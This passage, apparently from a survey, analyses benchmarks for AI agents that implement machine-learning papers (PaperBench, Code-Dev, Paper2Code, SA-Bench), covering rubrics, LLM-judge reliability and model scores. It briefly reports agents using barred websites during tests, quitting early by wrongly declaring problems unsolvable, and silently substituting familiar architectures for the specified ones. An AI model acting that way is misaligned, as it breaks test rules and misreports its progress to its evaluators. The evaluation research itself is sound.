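A third option is to measure each function's difficulty by removing it alone and having several agents attempt it repeatedly. AutoExperiment's one-function tasks already provide some of these measurements. Multiplying the functions' success rates would then predict the success rate for any larger set. For example, with n = 5, four functions at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give 0.13, while five at 0.7 give 0.17. The first set is slightly harder, even though its functions are easier on average.

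## Building a whole paper from scratch in PaperBench

In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents start with an empty folder and have to write the code for a whole machine-learning paper, then run its experiments. This is a much larger task than in AutoExperiment, which removes at most five functions from a working program. The PaperBench team works at OpenAI, which has since used the benchmark to test its new models.

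A PaperBench score covers much more than architecture, because replicating a paper also involves tasks such as loading data, coding the rival methods and measuring the results. But the rubrics include detailed requirements about networks, and a cheaper version called Code-Dev grades only the code.

### Twenty papers and no starting code

The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose reviewers chose them for special presentation. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that need several machines, a closed model or new data from people, and papers with too little detail to replicate. They approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write a rubric.

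The agent receives the paper and an addendum with clarifications from the paper's authors. Edward Raff succeeded more often at reimplementing papers by hand when their authors helped him, so the addendum probably makes PaperBench easier than working from the paper alone.

Agents may browse the web but may not use the authors' repository or anyone else's replication. A program searched the agents' logs for the barred web addresses. The agent had used one in 10 of 646 runs, and those runs scored zero. Agents can't see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what matters most.

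Each agent submits its code with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that should run all the experiments. The evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there. This makes it harder for an agent to get credit by typing the paper's numbers into a results file.

The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements of three kinds:

| Kind | What it covers | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
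| Code Development | The code contains a correct implementation | The encoder sorts rewards into 32 bins | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script ran that part successfully | The script tested a forecasting method on every dataset in a table | 4,076 |
| Result Match | The outcome agrees with the paper | Removing one term makes the forecasts worse | 566 |

One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, accounts for 1,815 of the execution requirements. The overall score is a plain average over the 20 papers, so this one counts no more than any other.

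Code-Dev grades only the 3,674 code requirements. Of the two versions, it comes closer to testing whether a model can implement what a paper describes, but the evaluators never run the code, so a program that crashes on its first line could in principle get full marks. Of the five meanings of "it works", Code-Dev checks only whether the code follows the paper. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can fully verify that code is correct without running it, and they recommend Code-Dev only as a rough, preliminary test. For OpenAI's o1, Code-Dev scores and scores on the full version had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in the other.

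Code-Dev is cheaper to run than the full benchmark. Starace and colleagues estimate that running o1 for 12 hours on each of the 20 papers in the full benchmark costs about $8,000, plus $1,320 for grading. For Code-Dev, they expect about $4,000 for the runs and $200 for grading, and the agents don't need a GPU.

### Down one branch of a rubric

Starace and colleagues print part of the rubric for a paper by Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), which introduces Functional Reward Encodings (FRE), an architecture for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by collecting rewards, numbers that show how well it is doing. FRE's encoder condenses some example situations and their rewards into a short list of numbers that represents the task. A decoder uses this list to predict the rewards of other situations. The policy, the network that chooses actions, also receives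 the list, so it can attempt a new task without further training.

FRE's rubric has 437 requirements, 306 of them about code. One branch runs from the whole paper to its methods, then to the FRE architecture, the encoder-decoder network, the encoder, and finally a rule for preparing the encoder's input. Under this rule, the code must rescale each reward to the range from 0 to 1, multiply it by 32 and round down.

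If rewards run from −1 to 1, a reward of 0.3 becomes 0.65 after rescaling and 20.8 after multiplying, so it belongs in bin 20. A program that rounds to the nearest whole number puts it in bin 21. That program would run and probably train about as well, because the network learns what each bin means. A performance test like the one in MLAlgo-Bench would almost certainly not detect the difference, but a judge who checks this requirement should.

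Even such a precise requirement doesn't settle where to put the highest reward, which becomes 1 after rescaling and 32 after multiplying. The 32 bins are numbered from 0 to 31, so there is no bin 32. If the program looks up each bin in a PyTorch table with 32 rows, the highest reward will crash it. A sensible programmer would put that reward in bin 31, and the judge would then have to decide whether the code still meets the requirement as written.

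The requirement at the end of a branch scores 1 or 0. Every node above it gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of a lower node and wᵢ is its weight. The weights reflect how important each part is to the paper, not how hard it is to code. The tree below is a simplified version of the FRE rubric. The weight of 3 for the methods is real, but most of the others are invented for the example.

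```
Whole paper
├── Data and environments            weight 1
├── Methods                          weight 3
│   ├── FRE architecture             weight 1
│   │   ├── Policy uses the encoding weight 1
│   │   └── Encoder-decoder network  weight 1
│   │       ├── Encoder              weight 1
│   │       │   ├── 32 reward bins   weight 1
│   │       │   └── 3 other items    weight 1 each
│   │       └── Decoder              weight 1
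│   └── Training method              weight 1
└── Experiments and results          weight 4
```

Suppose an agent rounds the rewards wrongly but gets the rest of the architecture right. It also sets up the data, completes half of the training method and runs no experiments.

| Node | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| Encoder-decoder network | (0.75 + 1) / 2 | 0.875 |
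| FRE architecture | (1 + 0.875) / 2 | 0.94 |
| Methods | (0.94 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.72 |
| Whole paper | (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.72 + 4 × 0) / 8 | 0.39 |

The agent scores 39%, and correct rounding would have added 1.2 percentage points. If the agent rounded correctly but didn't pass the encoding to the policy, the policy would have no input identifying its task, and the architecture would be useless for its main purpose. In this tree, the agent would lose 9.4 points for that mistake and keep the credit for everything else.

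Code-Dev gives partial credit, unlike execution accuracy in SciReplicate-Bench, where one wrong value fails the task. A Code-Dev score of 43% means that the code met requirements worth 43% of the total weight. A model could score 90% without producing a working network, so the score doesn't measure how many networks work.

The score also combines architecture with the rest of a paper's code, such as code that generates a language model's answers to a test set and grades them by exact match. Starace and colleagues don't report a separate score for networks, but the rubrics are public, so someone could calculate one by grading only branches like the one for FRE's encoder-decoder network. That would test more directly whether models can implement architectures.

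### Scores of the first models

Starace and colleagues ran most models three times on each paper, for up to 12 hours per run. In the basic scaffold, a model can use a command line, Python, a web browser and a file reader, and can end its run early. The iterative scaffold removes that option and prompts the model to take one step at a time. The table gives the scores in percent, with the three kinds of requirement in the last three columns.

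| Model | Scaffold | Full score | Code written | Code runs | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Basic | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | Basic | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | Basic | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Basic | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
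| o1 | Iterative | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Iterative | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | Iterative | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in the basic scaffold with 21.0%, the figure in Starace and colleagues' abstract. But o1 did better in the iterative scaffold, where its code score more than doubled. In the basic scaffold, every model except Claude often stopped early, declaring the work finished or a problem unsolvable. Much of o1's low score there came from giving up rather than from being unable to implement a method.

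Claude did worse in the iterative scaffold. Starace and colleagues suspect that they had tuned the scaffold's prompts in a way that suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if their only change had been to stop it from quitting. The ranking of the two best models depended on the scaffold.

DeepSeek-R1, the only open-weight model tested, beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in the basic scaffold but scored less than half as high as o1. Its scores varied widely. It got 33%, 21% and 55% in its three runs on a paper about estimating the hidden causes of data with diffusion models, but averaged 3% on FRE. One FRE run scored zero because it used a banned website.

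Other models varied as much. In three runs on the same diffusion paper, o3-mini scored 68%, 54% and 14% with the iterative scaffold. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend several runs per paper. The overall scores are still fairly stable, with a standard error below one point, because they are averaged over 20 papers and three runs.

On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4% with the iterative scaffold. This is almost the same as its code score in the full benchmark, so having to run the experiments as well doesn't seem to have made its code worse.

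All the models scored far higher on writing code than on running it, and Starace and colleagues conclude that models write plenty of code but have trouble integrating, testing and running it. These scores don't show how many of the networks were broken, because a submission without a working script gets no credit for execution or results, however good its code is. The agents' scripts also ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the evaluators allowed 12 hours. Training the networks in these papers usually takes much longer than a few minutes, so many of the agents probably never started the main experiments.

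### Doctoral researchers with 48 hours

To see how well people do, Starace and colleagues recruited eight researchers who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Each of four papers went to three researchers who felt confident about it. They had the same addendum as the models and a similar graphics processor, and they could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. After a week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

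On the three papers where that attempt lasted 48 hours, the researchers scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison favours the researchers somewhat, because their score is the best of three attempts while o1's is an average, and because they chose papers that suited them.

The agent was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour but barely improved after that, even when Starace and colleagues let it run for 36 hours. The human researchers progressed slowly in the first hours, perhaps because they were reading, and overtook the agent after about 24 hours.

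The researchers scored 72.4% on code requirements, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on matching results. Even people with the right training matched few of the results in 48 hours, so a low overall score doesn't prove that someone can't implement the method. The code score is the more useful comparison for architecture. o1 scored 43.3% on code, which suggests that its code fell well short of what a good researcher can write, although its score covers all 20 papers and the researchers' score covers only three.

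### How far to trust the judge

Grading one submission takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which grades each requirement separately. The judge first ranks the submission's files by relevance and reads as many of the top ones as fit in its context. It also receives the paper, the authors' clarifications and the neighbouring requirements. It then describes what a correct implementation should look like, compares this with the code and gives a 1 or a 0. The judge in LMR-BENCH had only the reference code for comparison, so it had less information for grading programs that took a different approach.

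To check the judge, the team collected partial replications of five papers. Some were modified from the original authors' code and others were written from scratch. People graded every requirement by hand, and several language models graded the same submissions. The table gives each model's F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly passing and wrongly failing code, and the grading cost per paper.

| Judge | F1, all requirements | F1, code requirements | Cost per paper |
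|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | $830 |

The team chose o3-mini because it was nearly as accurate as o1 for less than a tenth of the price. A human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The judge's overall F1 of 0.83 overstates how well it grades implementations. Its F1 was only 0.72 for code, compared with 0.94 for matching results, which often means comparing numbers in a log. Code-Dev therefore keeps the kind of requirement that the judge grades least accurately.

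An F1 of 0.72 doesn't translate exactly into an error rate, but a judge with that score might be wrong about roughly a quarter of the requirements. Suppose it is, that its mistakes are independent, and that all requirements have equal weight. The mistakes would then typically move a paper's score by

√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where n is the number of code requirements. For FRE, with 306, this is about 2.5 percentage points. For a paper with 36, the fewest in the benchmark, it is about 7 points. Unequal weights would make both figures larger. These random errors mostly cancel out over 20 papers.

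A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out. If the judge wrongly failed a quarter of the correct code and wrongly passed a quarter of the incorrect code, a submission that deserved 80% would get 65% (60 + 5), and one that deserved 40% would get 45% (30 + 15). Their scores would differ by 20 points instead of 40. A perfect submission would get 75%.

The real judge can't pass bad code at that rate, because an empty folder would then score 25%, and GPT-4o scored only 7.7% for code. Missing code is presumably easy to detect, while programs that attempt everything but get some of it subtly wrong are harder to grade. Better models produce more of these programs, so the judge may have become less reliable as scores have risen. Settling this would require new human grades for submissions from recent models.

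### Scores from laboratories since 2025

OpenAI published new results for the full benchmark in April 2025. This time the models could not browse the web, because information about the papers is online. o4-mini scored 24%, barely more than the older o1 at 23%, and o3 scored 18%.

Starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI switched to the 10 papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Its reports since then rank the models in the text but give the scores only in charts. GPT-5 beat the company's earlier models. In November, OpenAI reported a new high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for coding. In December, it reported that GPT-5.2 had come within one point of that score, and it then announced that GPT-5.2-Codex had beaten both. The two Codex models ran at "Extra High" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "high", so part of the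 Codex models' lead may come from longer reasoning.

Most scores published outside OpenAI are for Code-Dev, but they are sometimes reported without that label. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a public leaderboard page, lists only Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 63.5%. The page describes a test that includes running experiments and reproducing results, but Moonshot measured that score on Code-Dev, as an average of five runs.

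A model's score on the full benchmark can be much lower than its Code-Dev score. Starace and colleagues found that o1's full score was roughly 0.45 times its Code-Dev score plus 5 points. If Kimi K2.5 followed the same pattern, its 63.5% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 34% on the full benchmark. This estimate is rough because newer models may be much better than o1 at running experiments.

Moonshot compared Kimi K2.5 with three other models on Code-Dev. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 63.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which is also open-weight, scored 47.1%. Kimi K2.5 was level with GPT-5.2 and about nine points behind Claude Opus 4.5, two of the best commercial models of the time. Moonshot ran the Claude and GPT-5.2 tests itself, and the makers of those models might have got higher scores with their own scaffolds.

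All four models beat the 43.4% that o1 scored in early 2025. The best scored almost 30 points higher, less than a year later.

### Scaffolds built for replicating papers

Other groups have raised Code-Dev scores by designing scaffolds especially for turning papers into code. Hu and colleagues collected these results in August 2026:

| Scaffold | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| ReproAgent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% |
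| DeepCode | 73.5% |
| DeepReproducer | 63.2% |
| AutoReproduce | 49.6% |
| AutoP2C | 49.2% |
| PaperCoder | 45.1% |

The scaffolds used different language models, so the table can't show which design is best. ReproAgent and DeepCode score about the same overall but differ on individual papers. On a paper about shrinking language models by pruning, ReproAgent scored 67.8% and DeepCode 54.4%. On the diffusion paper that gave erratic results in 2025, DeepCode scored 87.0% and ReproAgent 78.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that ReproAgent benefits from recording each requirement and the evidence for it, which keeps interdependent files consistent. Without such a record, for example, the code for an encoder could become inconsistent with the code for the policy that uses its output.

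Hu and colleagues also report that ReproAgent beats Claude in the basic scaffold by 53.9 points, which is too high. Their 19.8% for the basic scaffold matches the average of the per-paper scores that Starace and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark (slightly below the 21.0% in that paper's abstract). On code requirements alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4%, so the gain is closer to 38 points. Some of that gain must come from the language model, because ReproAgent uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer and stronger.

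Moonshot's result for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggests that much of the progress comes from the choice of model. Opus scored 72.9%, within a point of ReproAgent and DeepCode.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a study that ran Code-Dev on an official "lite" selection of the papers and stopped the basic and iterative agents after one hour, because Starace and colleagues had seen little improvement beyond that. The shorter limit makes sense for o1, which stalled early, but it would lower the score of a model that keeps improving for longer. The study's scores aren't comparable with scores from all 20 papers.

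*DeepCode* (2025) includes comparisons with the human researchers' best attempts and with commercial coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. The best overall Code-Dev scores now match the researchers' 72.4% for code, but the agents' scores cover 20 papers and the researchers' cover only three, so this isn't yet evidence that agents implement papers as well as people do. The researchers also had to write their code and run their experiments within the same 48 hours, and could have spent longer on the code if Code-Dev had been their only goal.

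The top three scores and the researchers' score all fall between 72% and 74%, just under the 75% that a perfect submission would get from a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time. The closeness to 75% is probably a coincidence. To average 73.5% under such a judge, DeepCode would have needed almost flawless code for all 20 papers. More likely, the judge makes fewer mistakes on these submissions or accepts more faulty code.

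### Old papers and new models

The authors' code for nearly all 20 papers is publicly available online. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought contamination was unlikely to have affected the models they tested because the papers were so recent, but they warned that it could inflate later models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 came out more than a year after the conference. Blocking a website or turning off browsing stops an agent from looking up the code during the test, but doesn't stop it from using code the model saw in training.

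Memory is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the original repositories often leave out parts of the paper. Starace and colleagues don't expect even this code to get a perfect score. But a repository's core is usually the new method, including any new architecture, so memory would help most there. A model could recall FRE's encoder from its training data and still have to write the surrounding experiments itself.

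OpenAI could test whether a model relies on memory by using the separate set of papers that Starace and colleagues kept back for internal use. A model that relied on memory should do worse on papers whose code was not yet public when its training data ended. If the held-out set doesn't include papers that recent, someone would have to write new rubrics, and the original ones took the team several weeks per paper.

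## Reading code against the paper in Paper2Code and SA-Bench

Paper2Code and SA-Bench grade code without running it, as PaperBench's Code-Dev does, but they need much less preparation. In Paper2Code, an LLM judge reads the paper and determines what the code should contain. In SA-Bench, language models draft a list of specific claims from each paper, people correct the list, and a judge looks for each claim in the code.

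Inspection has a practical advantage over testing when a model writes a whole program. The hidden tests in SciReplicate-Bench work because every model fills in the same missing part of the same code. A program written from scratch has its own files, class names and tensor layouts, so no ready-made test will work with it, but a judge can still read it.

### PaperCoder's three stages

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, looked for links to code in the abstracts of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found them for only 19.5%. (The true share is higher, since some authors put the link elsewhere.) The team built a scaffold called PaperCoder to write the missing programs. It takes a language model through three stages:

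1. Planning: the model summarises what it has to implement, designs the files and classes, decides in which order to write the files, and collects the hyperparameters in a settings file.
2. Analysis: for each file, the model writes notes on the inputs, the outputs and the details of the paper that the file must follow.
3. Coding: the model writes the files one at a time, with the paper, the plan, the notes and all the earlier files in front of it.

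The order in which the model wrote the files affected the score. On a five-point scale, a single prompt containing the whole paper scored 3.28, and adding a general plan raised this to 3.40. Designing the files without deciding their order then lowered the score to 3.13, apparently because the model wrote files that relied on others it hadn't written yet. Deciding the order raised the score to 3.60, and the full PaperCoder scaffold reached 3.72. PaperCoder costs about 90 cents per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini.

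The benchmark has 90 papers, 30 from each conference. Seo and colleagues kept only papers with public code of fewer than 70,000 tokens, then used GPT-4o to pick the best repositories, so the papers are probably easier to implement than average.

### Grading with and without the authors' code

The judge, o3-mini at high reasoning effort, lists the components that a faithful implementation needs, criticises how the generated code handles each one, and gives an overall score from 1 to 5. The team averages several scores, typically eight. The judge is given both the paper and the authors' code in the reference-based version, but only the paper in the reference-free version.

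PaperCoder's scores depended on whether the judge had the authors' code for comparison. Without it, PaperCoder's programs averaged 4.74 and the authors' own programs 4.82, a difference that is not statistically significant. When the judge had that code, PaperCoder's average fell to 3.74.

Some of that drop may be unfair to PaperCoder. The authors' repositories are more than twice as long as the generated ones and may contain parts that the papers never mention. They can also contradict the papers. *ReproBridge* lists 238 contradictions between papers and their released code, found by an automated analysis and not checked by hand. Still, the reference-free scores for a generated program and the original differ by only 0.08, so they can hardly be sensitive to small departures from the paper.

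Seo and colleagues argue that reference-free grading can reliably replace reference-based grading because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.79. But their comparison seems to include weak systems, such as one given only the paper's abstract. Both grading methods can distinguish these systems from PaperCoder, which raises the correlation but doesn't show that a judge given only the paper can distinguish a faithful program from a slightly unfaithful one.

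In the main results, the same model wrote and graded the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspect that the judge in their own study favoured output from its own model family, so the same bias could have raised PaperCoder's scores.

The team also asked 25 first authors to rank several programs generated for their own papers, and 22 preferred PaperCoder's. Most (92%) said the best program would make reproducing their work easier than starting from scratch. Evaluators listed the main elements of each method and found 80% of them in the code.

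These are the best-informed judges available, but they spent only about 45 minutes evaluating ten programs, or four and a half minutes on each. That is enough time to see whether an attention layer is present, but hardly enough to notice a softmax over the wrong axis. The 80% is therefore better evidence that PaperCoder includes the right components than that it builds them correctly.

### 1,491 claims from 30 papers

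In August 2026, Hu and colleagues released SA-Bench, which uses much narrower questions. It breaks 30 papers from 2025 into 1,491 claims, each describing one decision that a reader could check in the code. The claims fall into four groups by the kind of semantic drift they can reveal.

| Kind | Claims | What the claims cover |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 523 | Layer sizes, thresholds and other hyperparameters |
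| Method | 503 | Equations, steps of an algorithm, components and their connections |
| Protocol | 300 | Datasets, rival methods and measures of performance |
| Order | 165 | Stages that the paper puts in an explicit sequence |

Hu and colleagues found these categories by reading an LLM judge's explanations for 312 failed requirements in a trial on five PaperBench papers. Language models drafted the claims from one to three sections at a time, because they tend to overlook details when reading a long paper all at once. People then spent one to two hours per paper correcting the drafted claims and rejected about 17% of them. Common mistakes were treating an earlier method the paper cites as part of the new one and turning a reported result, such as an accuracy, into something the code had to contain.

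The judge scores each claim on a five-level scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code implements everything in the claim |
| 0.75 | The core is correct, with a minor deviation |
| 0.5 | The main logic is there, but an important step is missing |
| 0.25 | A different approach replaces the core mechanism |
| 0 | The code has no implementation or contradicts the paper |

A number within a factor of three of the correct value normally scores 0.75. That is reasonable for a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.001, but generous for some parts of an architecture. A Transformer with 16 attention heads instead of eight is also within a factor of three, although it computes something different.

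### Scoring a claim by hand

One of the papers introduces SAM 2, a network that traces objects through a video. According to one claim, the network stores features from six past frames, and each location in the current frame uses cross-attention to collect information from them. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source (here, the current frame) and the keys and values come from another (the past frames). The cross-attention layer then adds its input to the result and applies a linear layer.

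Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in the OpenHands scaffold, instead wrote code that joins the past and current frames into one sequence and runs ordinary self-attention over all of it.

For example, suppose a single location has the value 10 in the current frame and the values 2 and 4 in two past frames, and all attention scores are equal. Cross-attention averages the two past values to get 3, and adding the input gives 13. Self-attention averages all three values to get 5.33, and adding the input gives 15.33. In a full-size video frame, the generated layer would also mix in values from other locations.

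A score of 0.25 fits the scale best. The claim is mainly about cross-attention, which the code replaces with a different mechanism, but the code does use the past frames, so 0 would be too harsh. A lenient grader could give 0.5, arguing that self-attention over the joined sequence still lets the current frame draw on the past ones. SAM 2 has 23 method claims, so giving 0.5 instead of 0.25 would change its method score by only about 0.01.

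The same agent also replaced SAM 2's image encoder, which works in four stages at different resolutions, with a standard Vision Transformer made of identical blocks. Hu and colleagues see such cases as part of a pattern in which agents fall back on familiar designs instead of building the one in the paper.

### Results for four models and three scaffolds

Hu and colleagues tested four models in three scaffolds: PaperCoder, a basic one modelled on PaperBench's, and OpenHands, which lets the model run its code and respond to errors. The agents had no internet access and a nominal limit of 45 minutes per paper.

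| Model | Scaffold | Overall | Numbers | Method | Protocol | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PaperCoder | 0.301 | 0.470 | 0.299 | 0.209 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenHands | 0.282 | 0.357 | 0.297 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 0.276 | 0.379 | 0.272 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic | 0.272 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.169 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Basic | 0.268 | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
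| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PaperCoder | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenHands | 0.243 | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PaperCoder | 0.241 | 0.339 | 0.278 | 0.148 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o | PaperCoder | 0.198 | 0.231 | 0.200 | 0.163 | 0.197 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.099 | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.093 |
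| GPT-4o | Basic | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.100 |

None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so the table is weak evidence of what the best systems can now do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight model in the group, came close to Claude.

The overall score understates how well the models did on the architecture. Hu and colleagues define the score as the average over all claims, but the published figures are unweighted averages of the four columns. The order column therefore counts for a quarter of the score, despite having only 11% of the claims. Weighting the columns by their number of claims would raise the best result from 0.30 to about 0.33.

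Claims about architecture fall mostly into the numbers and method categories, where the best configuration averages 0.38, compared with 0.22 on protocol and order. A protocol claim can require several datasets and competing methods at once, which gives the agent more to get wrong and has little to do with whether it can build the network.

Even these two columns don't measure only architecture, because they also include learning rates and loss functions. The sorting was also inconsistent. In one paper, reviewers moved a claim about which kind of attention each half of the network uses from the numbers category to the order category, although the claim doesn't describe a sequence of steps.

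Method scores are low even on their own. Across all 12 configurations, the judge gave full marks to 5.4% of method claims, no marks to 35.8%, and partial credit to the rest. nGPT, a variant of the Transformer, had the highest average method score of any paper, at 0.365, while SAM 2 averaged 0.173. Hu and colleagues suggest that papers are easier to implement when they put the specification in one algorithm box and one table of hyperparameters, but haven't measured this.

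### Why scaffolds help weak models most

PaperCoder raised GPT-4o's overall score by 0.116, Gemini's by 0.106 and Claude's by only 0.029, and it lowered DeepSeek's by 0.027. Hu and colleagues explain that a fixed sequence of steps helps weaker models, which struggle to organise such a large task, but can hinder stronger models, which already plan their work.

Running times support the first part of this explanation. On five papers in the basic scaffold, GPT-4o stopped after 94 to 189 seconds, while Claude ran for 16 to 22 minutes. In PaperCoder, GPT-4o ran for 13 to 29 minutes on four of the same papers, because the scaffold makes the model write every file in its plan. In OpenHands, which lets the model decide when to stop, GPT-4o stopped on two of the five papers without writing any Python files.

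Most of the improvement was in the score for numbers. With PaperCoder, GPT-4o's score for numbers rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and Gemini's from 0.13 to 0.34, while their method scores rose by only 0.08 and 0.06. The likely reason is PaperCoder's planning step, which collects hyperparameters in a settings file. Claude and DeepSeek scored higher on method with the basic scaffold than with either PaperCoder or OpenHands.

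Seo and colleagues found something similar on PaperBench's Code-Dev. Compared with the better of PaperBench's own two scaffolds, PaperCoder raised o3-mini's score by about 29 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16. It lowered the score of o1, which had been the strongest of the three models, by five points, though that result comes from a single run.

The second part of the explanation, that structure holds strong models back, has less support. The average changes for Claude and DeepSeek are small, but the changes vary widely between papers. PaperCoder raised Claude's score by between 0.06 and 0.13 on each of four papers, so it must have barely changed the score or lowered it on many others. With a different set of 30 papers, DeepSeek's average loss could easily become a gain.

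Hu and colleagues also argue that OpenHands gives its models the wrong kind of feedback. Error messages help a model fix crashes, but an implementation of SAM 2 with the wrong attention layer produces none. PaperCoder extracts a paper's requirements but never checks whether the finished code meets them.

### How literally to take a score of 0.30

The judge, GPT-5.5, has instructions to score strictly and to "prefer lower scores" unless the specific mechanism is visible in the code, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of the code was right.

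A program first searches the code for words from each claim and applies a few simple rules. If it finds no suitable evidence, the claim scores 0 without being sent to the judge, GPT-5.5. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens to 30–40% of claims. In total, 39% of claims scored 0, so this step must account for at least three quarters of the zeros. A correct layer could score 0 because of unusual names in its code. For the remaining claims, the prompt contains the two best-matching pieces of code, which may not be enough to judge a mechanism that spans several files.

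This also casts doubt on one of the main conclusions, that agents attempt most requirements but implement them incorrectly. Hu and colleagues searched the explanations for scores of 0 by keyword. They attributed 40.8% of the zeros to code that mentions the right terms but does something else, and another 16.2% to empty placeholders. If GPT-5.5 read at most a quarter of the claims that scored 0, it can't have found faulty or unfinished code in 57% of them.

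People checked 200 of the scores and agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements were over whether a method claim deserved 0.25 or 0.5, as in the SAM 2 example. But they checked the scores against the evidence the judge had cited, so they would probably not have noticed relevant code that the search had missed. A stronger check would be to grade the authors' own repositories the same way. If those scored 0.6, for instance, a score of 0.3 would be half that of the original code.

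### What reading misses and what running misses

A reader can miss a one-line fault that stops a whole program from running. Seo and colleagues ran five of PaperCoder's repositories and had to change 0.81% of the lines on average, for example where the code called an outdated function or used the wrong type of data. After the repairs, four of the five repositories reproduced at least part of the paper's results. The fifth failed because of its loss function.

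Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong method. *PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) describes an example in PaperCoder's code for a paper on learning from unlabelled images. The network should "whiten" its features, or transform them so that they are no longer correlated with one another. PaperCoder's code computed correlations between images instead. For 256 images with 64 features each, the correct table of correlations is 64 × 64, and the one in the generated code would be 256 × 256. Multiplying either table with the features on the appropriate side gives a 256 × 64 tensor, so the shape wouldn't reveal the mistake. A judge that compared the code with the original authors' code detected it.

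Hu and colleagues' ReproAgent scaffold uses both kinds of check for this reason. It runs the code to find crashes and missing files, and separately reviews it against the paper's requirements to find code that runs but does the wrong thing.

Reading the code can also catch faults in initialisation and dropout, which a comparison of output values normally doesn't test. But it works best when the paper describes what the judge should look for. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that models were best at noticing steps from the paper that were missing from the code, and worst at noticing important steps that appeared only in the code. SA-Bench's claims all come from the paper, so none covers an unwanted extra step.

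Some mismatches between a paper and its code are much easier to see in the code's output than in the code itself. *Dude* (2026) introduces a multi-agent system that finds more mismatches than earlier methods, but it missed one in which an activation function limited the range of a layer's outputs. No sentence in the paper directly contradicted a line of code, so the system would have had to work out the range itself. Running the layer on a few hundred inputs and printing the smallest and largest outputs could have revealed the mismatch in seconds.

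### A set of basis functions reduced to one

Liu and colleagues give another example of a method that PaperCoder oversimplified. The original paper introduced Universal Neural Functionals, networks that take another network's weights as input. Swapping two hidden neurons in that other network, along with their connections, doesn't change what it computes. The new architecture therefore has to be equivariant, meaning that reordering its inputs must reorder its outputs in the same way and change nothing else.

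Each layer does this by computing a weighted sum of basis functions. The paper's algorithm finds these functions by listing every valid way to group, or partition, the indices of the inputs and outputs. Each partition gives one basis function.

The simplest case is a layer that turns one list of numbers into another. It has two indices, i for the output and j for the input. If they are in the same group, i and j must be equal, and the basis function returns the input xᵢ. If they are in separate groups, j can take any value, and the function returns the sum of all the inputs. The layer is therefore

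yᵢ = a·xᵢ + b·Σⱼ xⱼ

where a and b are learned weights. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and both weights equal to 1, the outputs are 7, 8 and 9. The number of functions grows quickly. For a square table of weights whose rows and columns must be reordered together, there are four indices, which can be grouped in 15 ways.

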